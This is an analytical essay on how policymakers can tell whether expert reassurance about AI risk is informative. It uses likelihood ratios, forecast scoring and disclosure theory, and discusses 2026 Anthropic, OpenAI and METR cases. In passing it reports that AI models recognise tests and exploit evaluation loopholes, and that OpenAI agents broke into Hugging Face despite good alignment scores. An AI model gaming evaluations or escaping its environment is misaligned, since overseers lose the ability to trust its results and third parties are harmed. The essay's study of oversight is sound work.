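# How policymakers can judge whether expert reassurance about AI carries information

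## What makes an expert's reassurance informative?

Expert reassurance about artificial intelligence (AI) is a knowledgeable person's statement that an AI capability is distant, that a risk is small, or that a system is safe enough to use. Governments depend on such statements because few ministers or legislators can examine an AI system themselves, but they also hear warnings from people with comparable credentials. In October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council that humanity is more likely than not to lose control of advanced AI. At the same hearing, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Days earlier, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026)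 had reported the contrary view of LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta.

Policymakers who cannot settle the technical dispute can still ask whether an expert would have said something different if the facts were different. If not, the statement carries no information about the facts, however eminent the expert. This applies to warnings as much as to reassurance.

Expert reassurance about AI often combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the capability is far off. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". Evidence for this kind of claim would show what present systems cannot do, what researchers would still have to invent, and how quickly they have closed similar gaps before. The second claim is that harm is unlikely, which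 can be true even if the capability arrives next year. To judge it, policymakers need an account of the steps by which a capable system could cause harm, and of what would interrupt them. The third claim is that a particular system is safe. This rests on tests, safeguards and monitoring, and it may no longer hold after the developer changes the model.

LeCun made three claims at one event in Seoul, according to a Korean news report by Park (2026), *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that a superpowered AI cannot appear suddenly because progress is gradual and spread over many fields, and that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft. The first claim does not cover AI built over the next decade. The second, if correct, rules out a sudden takeover but not a slow loss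 of control. The third is reassuring only to a government that has those standards.

A reassurance can also be deliberately narrow. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction that AI will cause human extinction by 2030, but holds that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks. The date makes the claim more specific than "zero concerns", and a legislator who took it to mean that AI is safe in general would misread it.

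### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much a statement should change a listener's belief that a danger is real. It is the probability that the expert would make the statement if the danger is real, divided by the probability that they would make it if the danger is not. If the ratio is 1, the statement is equally likely either way and the listener learns nothing about the danger from it. A reassurance is informative when its ratio is well below 1, and a warning is informative when its ratio is well above 1.

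Under Bayes' rule, the listener's odds of danger after hearing the statement equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comparable cases are dangerous and 900 are safe, so a listener starts from a base rate of 10%. Expert A reassures in 99% of the safe cases and 90% of the dangerous ones. Of the 981 cases in which A reassures, 891 are safe and 90 are dangerous, so A's reassurance lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 9.2%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.99, or 0.91. A's warnings are much more informative. A warns in only 10 dangerous cases and 9 safe ones, so a warning raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 53%.

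Expert B reassures in 90% of the safe cases and 30% of the dangerous ones, a likelihood ratio of one third for danger. Hearing B's reassurance therefore lowers a listener's probability of danger from 10% to 3.6%. Whether that drop should change a decision depends on what the precaution costs and how bad the harm would be.

| | Chance of danger after reassurance | Chance of danger after a warning | Share of statements that are right |
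|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always reassures | 10% | (never warns) | 90.0% |
| Expert A | 9.2% | 53% | 90.1% |
| Expert B | 3.6% | 44% | 88.0% |

The last column is misleading. Ranking the three by how often they were right puts A first and B last, below a person who never looks at the case. B makes more mistakes than A because B raises 90 false alarms and A raises 9, but B catches 70 of the 100 dangers, while A catches only 10.

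The same calculation applies to warnings. If an expert warns in 99% of dangerous cases and 90% of safe ones, a warning raises the listener's estimate of the probability of danger only from 10% to 10.9%, so it carries as little information as A's reassurance.

All these results depend on the two percentages for each expert, which somebody has to supply. Lund and Iyer (2024), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, address this problem for courts that hear forensic experts in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*. Forensic experts often report a likelihood ratio, and some legal scholars would have jurors adopt it as their own. Lund and Iyer call this "Deferential Bayes" and regard it as a departure from Bayesian reasoning. The expert's ratio describes how the fingerprint or the glass fragment bears on the case. The juror's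 evidence is that this expert has expressed this opinion, and the juror must judge how probable that would be under guilt and under innocence. The best guide is the expert's results on test cases with known answers. If one expert has worked through many such cases without error and another has done a few and got several wrong, identical statements from the two deserve different weight.

Forensic laboratories can make test cases, but there are no past superintelligences, dangerous or safe, on which to test how often an AI expert gives reassurance. For claims about distant capabilities, the listener's percentages are therefore rough estimates. The ratio is still useful because it focuses attention on how often this expert would have given reassurance if the danger were real, which is the deciding number.

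### Reflexive defaults

A reflexive default is a judgment that an expert would give regardless of the evidence in the case at hand. "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a guard at a shop that thieves almost never rob. Every noise turns out to be the wind, so the guard stops getting up to check. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with the words "there are no robbers" on it could do the job as well. A doctor who tells every patient that nothing serious is wrong and a futurist who dismisses every new invention follow the same pattern.

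The longest of Alexander's stories concerns a queen whose island has a volcano with a one in a thousand chance of erupting in any year. Faint signs precede an eruption, and the queen appoints experts to watch for them. Some do this honestly, so they hedge and sometimes raise false alarms. Others secretly consult a rock that has "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident experts. After five hundred years, only the experts who rely on the rock remain at court, and they are still reassuring the reigning queen when the volcano erupts. Their reassurance had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because they would have given it in any year regardless of the signs.

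Alexander draws attention to a mistake on the listener's side as well. Someone who knows that a class of fears is groundless 99.9% of the time consults several experts. All of them agree that there is nothing to fear, and the listener's confidence climbs to 99.999%. The estimated danger has fallen from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. Yet the experts had looked only at the base rate that the listener already knew, so the right figure was 99.9% all along. The listener has counted one fact again each time an expert repeated it. (Opinions that are merely correlated cause a milder form of the same trouble.)

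*Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the essay, defends the rock by arguing that a default can be the best forecast available. If the town's other weather forecasters cannot really see hurricanes coming, the one who ignores the supposed signs gives better advice than they do, and the ships can sail. Similarly, the doctor sees about 160,000 people at two patients an hour over forty years. If she misses three cancers, one of them untreatable anyway, she has also spared many patients needless tests. Mowshowitz adds that real guards and doctors, unlike the rock, respond to some evidence, so a guard who ignores the wind will still react to breaking glass.

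These are fair points, but a default may be correct, and even the best forecast anyone could make, and still tell the listener nothing new. A government that pays for advice on a specific system needs the advice to be informative as well as correct. Mowshowitz does identify one real exception. A listener is often unsure which base rate applies, and an expert who repeats the default then confirms that the case belongs with the harmless ones. That has some value for a legislator who has no idea how often fears about new technology come true, but only the first time they hear it.

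Unlike Alexander's stories, one historical case can be checked with numbers. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experimental programme of tornado forecasts for eighteen districts of the United States and published success rates above 95%. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert had found what he called a "serious fallacy" (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, compared with 96.6% for Finley overall.

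By that measure, the rock did better than Finley. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the full counts, which show that Finley's forecasts were still informative. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of 2,803 forecast periods, a base rate of 1.8%. Finley predicted 28 of the 51, with 72 false alarms. When Finley forecast a tornado, the chance of one was 28%. When Finley forecast none, the chance was about 0.9%, half the base rate, whereas the rock's reassurance would have left it at 1.8% every day of the season. The likelihood ratio of Finley's reassurance was 0.46.

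Finley's table was possible because tornadoes are common enough to count. For rarer events, Mowshowitz suggests that the queen occasionally have someone dump something strange-smelling beside the volcano and see which advisers report it. This directly tests how an adviser behaves when there is something to find, which is what the listener most needs to know.

### No evidence of danger, and evidence of safety

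Officials may hear "we have found no evidence of danger" as "we have evidence of safety." How much the first statement supports the second depends on how likely the tests were to reveal a danger. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that a system has a dangerous ability, and that testers never raise a false alarm. If their tests would expose the ability 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If the tests would expose it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 8.2%. If nobody has tested the system, the chance remains 10%, even though an expert could truthfully say "we have found no evidence of danger."

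The LessWrong essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* argues that the more we would expect to see a sign of something if it existed, the more the lack of that sign counts as evidence against it. The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore too strong. Fossils form rarely, for instance, so a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence that a creature never lived. A policymaker who hears that no danger has been found should ask who searched, by what method, and how often that method would have found the danger if it existed.

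The last of these questions has become harder to answer for AI systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In the example, this means the detection rate has dropped by an unknown amount, making a clean result weaker evidence of safety. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, can have this weakness even when it reports many tests. The external review *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concluded that a model's failure on such tests is evidence that it lacks skills, but not decisive evidence that it could not scheme covertly in deployment.

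At the council hearing in New York, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, described an internal test in which OpenAI's agents reached the open internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Gioino quotes him as saying that the agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations". OpenAI took days to find out what had happened. The incident shows that agents can score well on those evaluations and still behave in ways the evaluations were meant to catch, though a single case can't show how often the evaluations catch such behaviour.

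Some developers have distinguished in practice between a lack of evidence of danger and evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did this even though they had not shown that the models would give such help.

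### Probability and ignorance

An expert who puts a risk at 1% may have strong reasons to think the system is safe, or may know almost nothing and have picked a small number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to tell these cases apart. The paper comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

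Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. An observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The observer can be only 1/6 sure that the next roll will show a star, because the evidence guarantees only one starred side. The chance of a star could be as high as 4/6, because the three hidden sides might also have stars. A reasonable estimate is 1/3, the share of visible sides with a star, if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, the strength of the evidence for a proposition, and the 4/6 Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The difference between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance.

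The same information can be expressed as three numbers that sum to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. In Lohn's scheme, the probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. A low probability can mislead because this calculation leaves out ignorance. A 1% risk might stand for 0.01, 0.99 and 0, from an expert with ample evidence of safety, or for 0.0001, 0.0099 and 0.99, from an expert with almost no evidence in either direction. Plausibility is 1% in the first case and 99% in the second.

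An analyst can account for an expert's reliability in the same way. If the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, they multiply the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will occur, and the expert's certainty that it won't, by 0.3 and assign the rest to ignorance. An expert who is wholly certain that no catastrophe will occur therefore contributes 0.3 of certainty that it won't and 0.7 of ignorance, which leaves catastrophe 70% plausible. Belief in catastrophe is still zero, so doubt about the expert does not count as evidence of danger.

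Lohn applies the scheme to a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. The two groups could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would then assign 0.4995 to certainty that it will not happen, and the concerned group only 0.0015. In that case, the groups would disagree only about the case for safety. Lohn thinks it more likely, given the groups' arguments, that their Beliefs differed too.

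The practical proposal is for policymakers to keep asking for a probability and add two questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it will not? The second matters most for judging reassurance, because an expert relying only on a default assumption will have little evidence to give. The questions also let experts say "we do not know". Gioino reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the New York council how large the risk is, and a single percentage would have hidden that.

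Lohn concedes that the method has weaknesses. Different rules for combining several experts' answers give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and the inputs are still guesses about things nobody can measure. People also have less practice stating Belief and Plausibility than stating probabilities, so their answers may be less accurate. The two questions are useful even without the arithmetic.

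### Scoring forecasts

When outcomes are known, forecasters can be judged partly on their records, including their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of fifty events, about ten of them should happen. Discrimination means giving different forecasts for cases that differ. Finley forecast a tornado in 55% of the periods that had one and in under 3% of those that did not, while the rock's forecast was the same in both.

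An expert can be calibrated without discriminating between dangerous and safe cases. Someone who assigns a 10% chance of danger to each of the 1,000 cases above is perfectly calibrated, because 100 of them are dangerous, but their forecasts give no information about which 100.

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. In the 1,000 cases, the person who always answers 10% scores 0.090. If the listener converts each expert's statements into the probabilities in the table, A scores 0.086 and B scores 0.068. This reverses the order given by the share of right answers, with B now clearly ahead.

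The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better. If an event occurs, a forecast of 10% scores 2.3, a forecast of 1% scores 4.6, and a forecast of zero scores infinity.

The choice between the two scores matters a lot for rare dangers. Suppose one of 1,000 possible events happens. A forecaster who says 0% every time has an average Brier score of 0.001, and one who says 0.1% every time has 0.000999. Under the log score, the second forecaster averages about 0.008, while the first receives an infinite penalty. Mowshowitz objects to Alexander's futurist that a person who puts every change near zero will see the Brier score "explode" when one of the changes happens. For rare events, that objection is right about the log score but not the Brier score. A government that compares advisers on rare dangers by Brier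 score alone could therefore fail to distinguish "very unlikely" from "impossible".

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. The project gave the title to roughly the top 2% of its participants. A retired civil servant with no training in computing might qualify by estimating the probabilities of elections, wars and price changes well. Most of the tournament's questions resolved within about a year, so the title is evidence of accuracy over similar periods and doesn't imply special knowledge of AI.

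## Why might an expert reassure whatever the evidence says?

On Alexander's island, the experts stop watching the volcano because the queen rewards confidence and punishes false alarms. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how such incentives change advice. In their models, the advice conveys less than the adviser knows, even though the adviser understands the evidence and the listener reasons well. An expert can therefore give the same reassurance in every case without being foolish, and sometimes without saying anything false.

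### Conflicts of interest

An adviser has a conflict of interest when one answer benefits them whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled how this affects advice in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The adviser knows something the listener does not, and can say anything without penalty. The listener cannot check the statement but knows how much the two sides' preferred decisions differ. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser can then convey only which of a few broad ranges the truth falls into. The further the two sides' interests diverge, the fewer ranges there can be.

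Suppose a risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a government wants the strictness of its rules to match the risk. Its adviser works for an AI developer and wants rules 10 points looser than that. If the government believed every report, an adviser who saw a risk of 60 would report 50. A government that expected this would add 10 to every report, so the adviser would report 40, and the government would then add 20. Each adjustment would prompt another, so the government could not learn the risk from exact numbers.

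A vaguer message can be believable. Suppose the adviser says "low" for risks up to 70 and "high" for anything above. The government sets its rules at the middle of the range it is told, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". An adviser who sees a risk of exactly 70 wants rules at 60, which is 25 points from either setting, so neither word is better for them. Below 70 they do better with "low", and above 70 with "high". The adviser therefore has no reason to lie, but "low" covers seven tenths of the possibilities, including a risk of 69.

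| Gap between the adviser's and the government's preferred rules | Most messages the government can tell apart | Risks covered by the most reassuring message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 0 to 36 |
| 5 points | 3 | 0 to 53 |
| 10 points | 2 | 0 to 70 |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 0 to 100 |

Going down the table, the reassurance stays true but covers a wider range of risk levels, until the last row, where the adviser says the same thing whatever the risk. A policymaker who hears that a risk is "low" or "manageable" can ask how high the risk would have to be before the adviser chose another word.

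The listener also has to know how far the expert's preferences differ from the government's, so declarations of interest are useful. Financial interests, such as shares, a salary or consulting fees, are the easiest to declare. But an expert who thinks regulation nearly always does harm also wants looser rules than the government does, and a register of financial interests would not show that belief.

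### Fear of looking biased

An adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants can still give uninformative advice. In Stephen Morris's model (*Political Correctness*, 2001), the listener suspects that some advisers are biased and always favour the same decision. An honest adviser wants to be trusted in future, and so has a reason to avoid recommending that decision, even when it is right. Morris showed that if the adviser cares enough about their reputation, the advice conveys no information.

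Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 expert statements, each about a different case, and one case in ten is dangerous. Alarmists, who warn about everything, make 200 of the statements. Honest experts, who can tell danger from safety, make the other 800. The honest experts see 80 dangerous cases, and what the ministry can learn from the statements depends on how many of those cases they report.

| When honest experts see danger, they | Share of warnings that come from alarmists | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
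|---|---|---|---|
| always warn | 71% | 36% | 0% |
| warn half the time | 83% | 25% | 5.3% |
| never warn | 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, the ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that an expert is an alarmist before they speak, and a 71% chance after they give a single accurate warning. Some honest experts will soften their next warning to avoid being taken for alarmists. Alarmists then give a larger share of the remaining warnings, so an honest warning damages an expert's reputation even more. By the last row, 800 honest and competent experts are giving reassurance with a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it carries no information.

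In Morris's model, the listener later learns the truth and revises their opinion of the adviser, which the example leaves out. This gives some protection to an expert whose warning turns out to be right, but very little if the warning is about something twenty years away.

The model also works in reverse. Where people suspect any reassuring expert of working for the industry, an honest expert who thinks a system is safe has a reason to express concern. Which answer avoids suspicion depends on the audience, so policymakers can usefully compare what an expert tells investors, other researchers and a parliamentary committee.

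### Silence about evidence

Experts and companies can also reassure by leaving things out. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that a listener should treat such silence as bad news. Their argument applies to evidence that its owner can withhold but cannot fake.

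Suppose five AI companies have safeguards that score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on the same test. If no company publishes its score, a government can only assume that each has the average, 50. The companies with 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing. The other three then average 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the company with 30 publishes. The government can then work out that the company that hasn't published has the lowest score.

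This reasoning fails if the listener does not know whether the evidence exists, because a company that never ran the test would also be silent. It also fails if a company cannot prove its result to outsiders, or if the listener never considers what the silence means. The most important exception for AI is legitimate secrecy. A full account of how testers bypassed a safeguard would help attackers, and details of a training method are very valuable to competitors.

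Companies with low scores can hide among those that have good reasons for secrecy. Suppose there are now two companies at each score, and one of each pair has a good reason for secrecy and will stay silent whatever its score. These five average 50. If the other two companies with scores of 10 and 30 also stay silent, the average for all seven silent companies is 41, which is better than either could get by publishing. A government can separate these two from the other five only if someone it trusts looks at the evidence, or at least checks the reason for withholding it.

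### The Challenger estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its seven crew in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

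The engineers' figure had a basis in experience. A range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. He thought that special care over parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA instead argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. This argument gives the same result for any crewed vehicle, however badly built.

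Estimates of how often the shuttle's main engines would fail also varied with the source. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 failures in 100 reasonable. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000. The Marshall engineers' managers again said 1 in 100,000. The lowest estimates came from the company that sold the engines and the officials who had to defend the programme.

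NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of at least two losses was about 39% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep the money coming, which is a conflict of interest of the kind Crawford and Sobel describe. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, because they were barely communicating with their own engineers. Congress could not have told which was true, but the difference hardly mattered for its purposes, because in both cases the managers would have given much the same number for a far more dangerous shuttle.

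### Anthropic's account of its own acceleration

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, regularly publishes reports on the risks of its own systems. Its February 2026 report covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace, and rated the risk of catastrophe from this as very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that rating in May. It agreed with the rating but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had cited a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a negative. METR based its own conclusion on later evidence, including its tests of the model. Anthropic's reassurance was probably correct, but a reader who had only the report could not have known that.

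In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also reported signs that AI was accelerating its research. The company was "less confident in this assessment" for an unreleased system called Model 2 than in prior risk reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

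The size of the acceleration mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages severe risks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, summarises the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

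In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

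"Not yet by a factor of 2" is accurate for 1.97, and would be just as accurate for 1.2. Like "low" in the example of the government and the developer, the wording is true both of a company far from its threshold and of one about to cross it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In Anthropic's favour, it gave METR the private version that made the comparison possible.

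METR published that review on 5 November together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined test scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were now improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

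Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of "twice" ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's team disagreed among themselves and said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

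Readers cannot narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and noted that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

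The missing pages look like a case for the secrecy exception to Grossman and Milgrom's rule, under which readers would treat them as bad news. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals, and the danger would grow if rivals used them to move faster. Anthropic would therefore have reason to redact such material whether or not it was alarming. The redactions are easier to interpret because METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that people outside the company have read the evidence and came away believing that acceleration was greater than Anthropic's August report had suggested. METR also said that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations, so the full text might not settle the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in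 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the study, but thinks that Congress should subpoena the rest.

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, and its position changed within days in its filings for investors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company amended its registration statement at the start of November and added text on AI safety. Cotra quotes the company as saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's two documents appeared on 5 November, and Cotra wrote the next day that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows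 this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The wording also meant that Anthropic did not have to withdraw what it had said in August.

### OpenAI's safety cases and dismissals

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, changed how it produces its own assurances that autumn. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's new controls, which followed a pause from 20 September to 1 October after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now prepares safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

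A safety case, a written argument that a model is safe, gives reviewers specific claims to challenge, though it can be wrong in ways its writers did not imagine. How much an approval tells outsiders depends on how often reviewers reject a safety case. A developer that writes and reviews its own safety cases, and earns money when a model ships, has an obvious reason to approve them. If OpenAI reported how many models its reviewers had held back or sent for more work, and why, outsiders could begin to estimate how it treats dangerous models.

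Policymakers would also need to know whether employees can object. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

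Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting sensitive information, and concern for safety does not exempt an employee from its rules. But other employees will react to what they believe happened. If they conclude that speaking frankly with evaluators can end a career, fewer of them will raise problems, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. OpenAI's next assurance will then meet fewer visible objections whether or not the model is safe. Written rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators, agreed with the evaluators in advance, would reduce this loss of information.

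### Statements against interest and outside access

Courts have long given extra weight to statements that harm the person who makes them. US federal rules of evidence, for instance, admit some second-hand testimony if the original statement was so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The likelihood ratio explains why such statements are informative. A company has little reason to announce a danger that does not exist, so it is more likely to give a warning when the danger is real.

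Suppose a company that finds a danger admits it 40% of the time and gives reassurance the other 60%. When there is no danger, it gives reassurance 98% of the time and mistakenly reports a danger the other 2%. If the chance of danger is 10% before the company speaks, a report of danger raises it to 69%, while reassurance lowers it only to 6.4%.

A company's reassurance carries information only if the company sometimes admits to danger. A record of such admissions therefore makes its later assurances more credible, provided the admissions really were awkward for the company.

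In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models, with a two-week pause in some training. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its own safety framework. OpenAI also added safety monitoring that takes about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Companies that compete on speed rarely slow down or use extra computing power without a reason, so the pause was good evidence that OpenAI had seen something that worried it.

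Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause, and pointed to its 186-page August report. That may have been true, but a company that wanted to stay ahead would have given the same answer if its safeguards were weak, so the answer is little evidence that they were strong. Anyone judging the claim has to read the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does include some admissions. Its limitations section raises the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

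Anthropic's November statement about its threshold is harder to classify. The company told prospective investors that it had reached a level its own policy treats as a warning, but that news may also have appealed to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October filing as Anthropic saying that it plans to have AI improve AI and will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who accepts that plan would see dramatic acceleration as good news. Securities law also affects what such filings reveal. Companies can be sued for leaving out a serious risk but face almost no penalty for listing too many, so filings tend to contain warnings by default.

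The admission also had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would once have had. Under its earlier policy, the company had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this pledge with more flexible responses, and that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics naturally took the loss of such a demanding promise as a bad sign, but it also removed a reason for the company to avoid finding that it had reached a threshold. Regulators who attach heavy consequences to a company's own measurements face the same trade-off, unless someone else does the measuring.

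Outside access makes false reassurance harder to sustain. If an independent reviewer exposed half of the false reassurances in the example above, the chance of danger after a reassurance that survived review would be 3.3% instead of 6.4%. How much a real review achieves depends on its terms, and the terms of METR's reviews have varied even with a single company.

METR (2026) carried out its September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Even so, a veto weakens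 every favourable review published under it, because readers cannot know how many critical ones the company would have blocked. For the November study, METR had much more data, control of its conclusions, and the right to disclose redactions. But Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

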